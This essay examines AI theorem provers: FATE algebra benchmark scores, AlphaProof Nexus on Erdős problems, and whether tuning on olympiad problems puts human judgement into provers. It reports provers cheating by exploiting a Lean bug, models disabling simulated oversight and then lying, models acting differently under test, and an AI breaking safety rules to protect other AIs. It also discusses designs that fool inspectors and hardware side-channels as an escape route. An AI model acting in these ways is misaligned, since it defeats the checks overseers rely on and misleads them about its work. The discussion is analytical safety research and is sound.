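A conjecturer that takes a long enough random walk through a connected finite network of theorems visits each theorem in proportion to the total strength of its links, regardless of where it started. This is a standard result about random walks, with some technical exceptions. If the network is split into disconnected parts, the conjecturer never leaves the part where it started.

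STP's conjecturer doesn't wander in this way, because it starts again from LeanWorkbook problems in every round. This ties its exercises to mathematics that people care about, but also makes it unlikely to reach distant subjects. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another conjecture generator, reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even though the seed problems are diverse.

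### Graduate algebra

Most contest problems need little theory, so a prover can do well on them even if it can use only a small part of Mathlib. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests provers on abstract and commutative algebra, where most of the work is applying definitions and known theorems. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems from honours and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

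Nearly twenty mathematicians spent four days collecting 400 candidate problems for the two harder sets, FATE-H and FATE-X. Five contributors to Mathlib wrote 200 of them in Lean, and two reviewers each spent more than 20 hours checking the statements. The researchers also gave problems written in ordinary language to doctoral students and postdocs in algebra, who had half an hour per problem on average and solved 73% on FATE-H and 21% on FATE-X.

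The first provers did far worse. They usually worked out a proof in words before writing it in Lean, so experts could mark the two parts separately. In the table, the Lean scores allow 64 attempts per problem and the scores for proofs in words allow one:

| Model | FATE-M, Lean | FATE-H, Lean | FATE-H, in words | FATE-X, Lean | FATE-X, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 62.7% | 3% | 39% | 0% | 9% |
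| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48.7% | 2% | 48% | 0% | 8% |
| Kimina-Prover | 36.0% | 2% | 35% | 0% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 33% |

DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, did about as well as the human algebraists when writing proofs in natural language, but it could not turn any of these proofs into correct Lean. OpenAI's o3, another general model, scored 3% on FATE-H, matching the best prover.

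These 2025 scores are badly out of date. By that December, Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X. The early failures are still informative because experts examined them closely enough to test explanations for them.

### Contest habits or a thin library?

One explanation is that training on contest problems gives a prover skills that are of little use elsewhere. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 both grew out of the general model DeepSeek-V3, but only 39% of the prover's natural-language arguments on FATE-H were correct, compared with 71% of R1's. Jiang, He and colleagues observed that R1 sometimes found and repaired a flaw in its argument, whereas the prover tended to start again or rephrase the same idea, and sometimes questioned the problem or tried to cheat.

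This doesn't show that contest training made the prover worse at algebra. Its natural-language arguments were about as good as DeepSeek-V3's, so its specialized training seems to have added little, while R1's more general training added a lot. Contest habits also can't explain why R1, which is not a specialized prover, failed in Lean too.

The other explanation is that Mathlib covers advanced subjects too thinly, but the provers solved none of the 100 problems in FATE-X, including the 62 that needed no new definitions. The other 38 use concepts that Mathlib did not define, such as Gorenstein rings, and need an average of 2.4 new definitions each. The definitions come with the problem, but a prover has to derive even their basic properties itself, and the models rarely wrote the lemmas needed to do so.

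The errors in the Lean code suggest a third explanation, that the provers had not learned Lean's Mathlib library well. Experts looked at the 39 FATE-H problems for which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had a correct argument in words. In 35 cases its Lean code used Mathlib theorems or definitions that don't exist, or used real ones incorrectly. In 36 it misused the Lean language in other ways, and the code departed from the argument in only three. R1 invented or misused parts of Mathlib in 70 of 71 cases.

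Contest training may be partly responsible for this. A tactic such as `nlinarith` can finish many contest inequalities, but a proof about rings and ideals may need a dozen library theorems by their exact names. A prover trained mostly on contest problems gets little practice using them. If so, its difficulty was more with writing Lean for unfamiliar subjects than with mathematical reasoning.

Claude Opus 5 scored much higher on *Formal Conjectures* when it could run Lean and revise its work, which supports this view. The library was the same both times, so much of the early gap on FATE probably came from errors that feedback from Lean can fix.

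### Research problems in Lean

AlphaProof, which was trained on contest problems, scored up to 48.7% on 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*. Only 50 of the statements are solved research problems. Another 43 are checks or basic facts about new definitions, and seven are textbook results, so a prover could score 50% without proving any of the research results.

*Formal Conjectures* also has a test set of 100 statements that were open when its maintainers chose them. AlphaProof, Gemini 3.1 Pro and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them in their first runs, which had modest budgets. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini writes Lean proofs and can pass smaller goals to AlphaProof.

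In a larger and more successful effort, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection. It resolved nine (2.5%), including two questions that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences (8.9%), improved a bound in convex optimization and answered a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry.

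The researchers put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost per attempt, each resolved Erdős statement cost about 39 times as much on average, because most attempts failed.

A conjecture can be called "open" even if few people have tried to prove it. The instructions for choosing the sequence conjectures excluded famous open problems, and *OEIS Open* notes that most of the conjectures have probably received little attention. Counts of solved Erdős problems also need careful reading. In their survey, Jiang, Liang and colleagues discuss a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures labelled "open" and reported 13 successes. They warn against treating this as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that the AI found in the literature.

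It is also unclear how much AlphaProof's contest training contributed. The Chinese news site ITHome describes four versions of AlphaProof Nexus. The simplest consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Lean compiler, which checks each attempt and returns error messages. A second version adds AlphaProof, a third adds an evolutionary process that scores and combines drafts, and the full version combines all of these. The full version found the nine Erdős results, but *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the simplest could reproduce all of them.

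AlphaProof was therefore not necessary for any of the nine, though it may have made some of them cheaper to solve or more likely to be solved. The comparison favours the simple version, because the full version had already shown that these nine could be solved. To find out whether the simple version would have done as well, the team would have to run it on all 353 with the same budget.

### Fixed concepts and new ones

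Hubert and colleagues see a basic difference between contest problems, which draw on a fixed stock of concepts, and research, which keeps needing new ones. AlphaProof can invent an intermediate claim, but its training never rewarded it for inventing a definition that makes a whole group of later theorems easier to prove. Minimo has the same limitation. Ota and colleagues' agent goes a little further by saving lemmas, but it also adds no new concepts.

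Current tests of research mathematics in Lean hardly measure the ability to develop a theory, because somebody has to define the concepts before the test begins. They are also weighted towards number theory and combinatorics, whose problems often look like contest problems. Only 180 of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures* belong to algebraic geometry. Doing well on such a collection shows that a contest-trained prover can solve harder problems, but not that it can develop a theory.

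The tests also give no credit for some valuable kinds of progress. *OEIS Open* accepts only a proof or disproof, although mathematicians would also value an argument that connects an obscure conjecture to a famous one.

### The role of general-purpose models

Contest-trained provers produced only a small part of AI's contribution to open problems in 2026. Aarhus University, where one of AlphaProof Nexus's developers works, says that the strongest systems are typically built around general models such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro. This holds for systems that write Lean and for those that write in ordinary language.

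A system doesn't have to be a dedicated contest prover to solve open problems. Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable, a general-purpose model, to find his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. GPT-6 Astra, which disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture in the tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, is also a general model. Contest practice may still have helped, since general models have almost certainly trained on many contest problems and solutions written in ordinary language.

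Lean is still important in this work, often for checking results that have already been announced. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI's Lean proof uses the problem statement from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, changing only technical details such as imports and notation.

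## Does tuning on human problems put human judgement into the prover?

Some AI safety researchers would prefer powerful systems that contain as little information about people as possible. A prover trained on random triangles looks like a good candidate, unlike the general-purpose models behind many recent results, which were trained on enormous amounts of human writing. But the prover's developers still look at human problems when they choose its design, so information about people could reach it indirectly.

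### Why keep people out of a model?

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge safety researchers to put more work into systems without "human models", meaning anything in a system that represents what people want, approve of or do. They worry mainly that a human model makes the system's work harder to check. In their example, an AI system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the plans. If the system models what people find convincing, a bad design may pass because it looks good.

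An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the system's designs are good and inspectors pass 95% of the good ones. If the system has no information about the inspectors, perhaps 10% of its bad designs also pass, so a design that passes is good with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%. If the system has learned which designs inspectors tend to pass, and 80% of its bad designs pass, the probability falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

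Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, because they think a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. If a programming error reversed a system's goal, they would rather the goal had been about puzzles than about human preferences.

A related plan, known as STEM AI, is to train a powerful model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also inspect the network's internals to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything else. The narrow training should make this inspection easier, because noticing that a network represents people at all is probably simpler than working out whether it does so to help or deceive them.

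*OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, a 2022 online discussion, applies these ideas to Polu and colleagues' prover. One commenter called such research very harmful because it makes AI more powerful. Another replied that, among research that does so, this was some of the best for safety, and cited both STEM AI and Kumar and Garrabrant's post.

Another commenter pointed out that writing a proof and writing a program are in a precise sense the same task, so a good prover may be close to being able to write new AI. The reply was that writing an AI is not the same as running it. That is true, but somebody might run it, and the program could learn about people even if the model that wrote it never reasons about them.

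Such a prover might also be of limited use for making AI safe. The same discussion raises the point that the hard part may be finding the right definitions and theorems, not proving them. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly concede that even a complete solution to theorem proving would not obviously lead to a better future.

Kumar and Garrabrant also doubt that anyone can keep human information out completely. They observe that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. When people inspect a system's output, reject it and debug the system, they also push later versions towards whatever passes inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation" and consider it weaker than training directly on human approval, because it happens less often.

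Tuning a prover on olympiad problems is outer-loop optimization, which happens far less often than the training inside the loop. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning used about four billion training examples, while its developers compared versions of its translator on 100 problems.

### Three claims behind one phrase

"Free of human knowledge" can mean that a prover wasn't trained on human proofs, that people had no influence on what it is good at, or that it contains no knowledge about people. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

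Similar phrases cause the same confusion elsewhere. The Washington Post (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher said a general model solved a mathematical problem without human input. He presumably meant that nobody helped the model during the attempt, since general models learn from human text.

| Claim | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human proofs in training | True | True of the models trained only on random theorems | False |
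| No human influence on what it is good at | False | False | False |
| No knowledge about people | Almost certainly true | Almost certainly true of the models trained only on random theorems | Probably false |

AlphaGeometry comes closest to satisfying all three claims. Trinh and colleagues trained its language model from scratch on random theorems, with a vocabulary of 757 tokens. The texts describe points, lines, circles and the relations between them, so the model could not have learned about people, computers or tests. The only claim it doesn't satisfy is the one about influence, because people wrote its rules and its list of constructions.

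AlphaGeometry2 is harder to classify because it has several parts. Its language models use Gemini's architecture (the layout of the network), which doesn't include any of Gemini's training. But one of them had earlier training on mathematics, which may have included human proofs.

Chervonyi and colleagues also used Gemini to translate problems into the formal language. They gave it several dozen hand-translated examples, asked for five translations of each new problem and had Gemini combine these into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that the language can express. Gemini contains a great deal of information about people, but here it gives the prover only a formal statement about a figure.

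The claim about proofs is false of AlphaProof, because it learned from Mathlib. It probably also learned something about people from the code and mathematical text in its pretraining. Programmers write comments and error messages for other people to read, and school exercises often describe people sharing sweets or catching trains. AlphaProof must have learned far less about human behaviour from such text than a general model learns from novels and internet arguments, but nobody has published a measurement.

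Knowledge about people would be hard to filter out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to remove discussion of AI from general training text, along with unfavourable mentions of other intelligent non-humans. The filter flagged 9.3% of the data. People appear in far more text than AI does, so a similar filter for people would leave little behind. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, developers can hardly be sure of finding every instance of unwanted material in such large datasets. A developer who wants a prover with no knowledge about people would do better to generate the training data, as AlphaGeometry's team did.

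### How much information can get in?

Information theory puts a limit on what developers can pass to a prover by choosing between versions of it. The unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let C be the choice of one version out of K, and let X be anything the choice might reveal, such as the tastes of an olympiad jury. Then

I(C; X) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ K,

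where I(C; X) is the information that C carries about X, and H(C) is the uncertainty about C beforehand. The first inequality holds because a choice can't reveal more than its own uncertainty, and the second because uncertainty is greatest when all K versions are equally likely to win.

Choosing one of 100 versions carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. It carries less if the team can guess the winner in advance. If one version has a 90% chance of winning and the other 99 share the rest equally, the limit is about 1.1 bits.

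A developer who reads a failed problem and extends the system can pass on much more judgement. Chervonyi and colleagues noticed that AlphaGeometry's engine could not handle two points with different names and the same position, an ability they describe as crucial for hard problems. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It can be easier to start from a new point X′ where line a meets the circle, and prove that X′ also lies on b. Since a and b meet only once, X′ and X are the same point, so X lies on the circle.

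Olympiad contestants call this trick the method of phantom points. The team rebuilt the engine to handle this argument, although the language model still has to propose X′. Choosing among existing versions could not have added this ability, because none of them had it.

Rough estimates show how much these routes differ. They assume that English and program code both carry about one bit per character, which is close to Claude Shannon's estimate for English.

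| Route into the prover | Assumption | Upper limit, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of 100 versions | All equally likely to win | 6.6 bits |
| Making 50 such choices in a row | The same each time | 330 bits |
| Adding a predicate or an engine feature | 5,000 characters of definitions and code | 5,000 bits |
| AlphaProof's million translated problems | 200 characters each | 200 million bits |
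| AlphaProof's pretraining | 3 billion parameters of 16 bits each | 48 billion bits |

The size of the network limits the last row, because the text contains more information than the network can store. In every row, most of the information would be about mathematics or programming, not people.

The number of bits in a choice is a poor measure of how much it affects a prover's abilities, though. Leaving a subject out of the training data is a yes-or-no decision, so it carries at most one bit. Kimina-Prover's developers left out both geometry and combinatorics, which changed what their prover would be good at more than hours of fine-tuning might have. A few bits are enough to choose between abilities that the training data can produce, but not to supply a body of knowledge that the data lacks.

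### Human taste in olympiad problems

Tuning on olympiad problems may put human judgement into the prover because people choose those problems. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the best people need about 100 minutes for an IMO problem and ten for an AIME problem. A jury would not choose a problem that takes a month, a computer search or a new theory, so a team that keeps whichever prover scores best on IMO problems favours provers suited to short solutions by known methods.

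Contest skill is also partly separate from mathematical knowledge. A mathematician writing in Scientific American recalls setting aside calculus and linear algebra in her last year of school to concentrate on olympiad-style problems. Developers who select for contest scores may unintentionally neglect other mathematics in a similar way, because those scores don't show gaps in the prover's knowledge outside the contest.

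Taste in olympiad problems also seems stable enough for a program to exploit. Duan and colleagues report that HAGeo, the solver that favours points with numerical coincidences, solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 IMOs in under 20 seconds each. Two problems are a small sample, and neither was among the hardest, but heuristics that suit older olympiad problems evidently worked on these newer ones too.

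However, a prover can be good at problems people like without sharing their taste. When AlphaGeometry solved Problem 1 of the 2004 IMO, its program for tracing back through the proof found that the conclusion holds without the translated problem's assumption that point O is the midpoint of BC. (The original problem also requires another point to lie between B and C, which the more general version does not guarantee.) The midpoint may have made the problem neater for people, but the program did not take neatness into account.

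Difficulty for AlphaGeometry also only partly matches difficulty for humans. Trinh and colleagues compared the length of AlphaGeometry's proofs with contestants' average marks. The three solved problems with the lowest human marks also needed the longest proofs. For problems on which contestants averaged more than 3.5 marks out of 7, there was essentially no correlation (−0.06). If tuning had given AlphaGeometry a human sense of difficulty, proof length should have been related to marks on these easier problems too. The agreement on the hardest three may only mean that long arguments are hard for both people and provers.

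Tuning therefore puts human judgement into a prover, in the sense that people's views about which mathematics is worth doing affect what the prover can do. This doesn't mean the prover has learned anything about people.

### Would an octopus have set the same problems?

*Side-channels*, a forum post from 2022, proposes a test for whether training data reveals facts about our world. The data is safe in this sense if it would have been just as likely in a universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the AI. The post's best example of safe data is the games a program plays against itself to learn Go.

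AlphaGeometry's random theorems do fairly well on this test, because an octopus that studied flat surfaces would probably also discover triangles and circles. The list of constructions does less well, because the octopus might not be interested in excentres. AlphaGeometry2's extensions do worse still, because they follow the problems that human juries happened to set over 25 years, and AlphaProof's pretraining text fails completely.

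Taken literally, though, the test would also exclude Go, because people invented its rules and chose its 19-by-19 board. A better question is how much the data reveals, and about what. A very capable reader of IMO geometry problems might infer that the people who wrote them like symmetry and can't keep track of hundreds of steps. The reader would still not know that these people respond to flattery, or that they run programs on computers and sometimes inspect those programs.

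Knowledge of the second kind is more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes leading models that can use information about themselves or their circumstances. This ability, known as situational awareness, lets a model behave differently when someone is testing it. AlphaGeometry cannot tell a test from ordinary use, because a given problem is the same string of symbols in both.

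Commenters on *Side-channels* object that the computer itself can also leak information to a program. Each decision about how a machine rounds numbers, for example, might give the program a few bits of information about its hardware. The post's author replies that developers can prevent nearly all of this by making the computation fully deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result. Such leaks would matter for a far more capable system that was trying to escape. They are unrelated to tuning on olympiad problems, and a program that plays only Go would be exposed to them too.

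A more practical objection is that a prover can learn to cheat without learning anything about people. For example, it could exploit a bug in Lean like the one DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on for a miniF2F problem.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about inspection also applies here, where the inspector is software instead of a human. A proof that passes the checker used in training is weaker evidence than one that also passes a separate checker, which the prover could not have adapted to. Keeping people out of the training data therefore protects the checks that humans do, such as reading the formal statement, but not the checks that Lean does.

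### Provers that start from human text

The argument that tuning supplies too few bits to put much human judgement into a prover assumes that the prover has no other source of knowledge about people. Many newer provers start from general language models, which already contain such knowledge, so tuning only has to favour versions that use it.

Contest results suggest that small changes can bring out abilities a model already has. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* recalls that no model did well at first on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March 2025. Its author thought at the time that the available models had much of the "raw material" for many of the problems and that minor improvements could be enough. Google's Deep Think later solved one of the problems he had in mind.

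The same could happen with unwanted abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some general models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests after being told to reach a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about what they had done. If a team used a language model to judge which prover's written arguments were most convincing, it might favour a version that had learned to sound convincing. Choosing by the number of proofs that Lean accepts is safer in this respect, because a persuasive explanation can't make a wrong proof pass. For a prover built on a general model, how success is judged therefore matters more than whether the problems came from an olympiad.

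*AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human writing may explain some misbehaviour, such as an AI system breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems even though this doesn't help with its user's task. This explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a prover such as AlphaGeometry would avoid the problem, but one built on a general model could inherit it.

Developers have strong reasons to use general models anyway. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI's result came from a model that the company says was not specific to the IMO. If so, it was tailored to olympiads less than AlphaGeometry was, yet it contains far more information about people. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half of the ten research questions in the first round of First Proof. Those questions were in ordinary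 language, which AlphaGeometry's model can't process. Kumar and Garrabrant had foreseen that modelling people might be the best way to perform well at many tasks.

More recent safety proposals accept human text and try to control what a system does with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict but have no goals. It is meant to separate the fact that someone made a statement from whether the statement is true, because people can lie or be mistaken. Such a system could use everything people have written about mathematics, and it would know a great deal about people. Its safety would depend on whether training can prevent it from developing goals, which is much harder to check than whether a vocabulary of 757 geometric tokens includes a word for "person".
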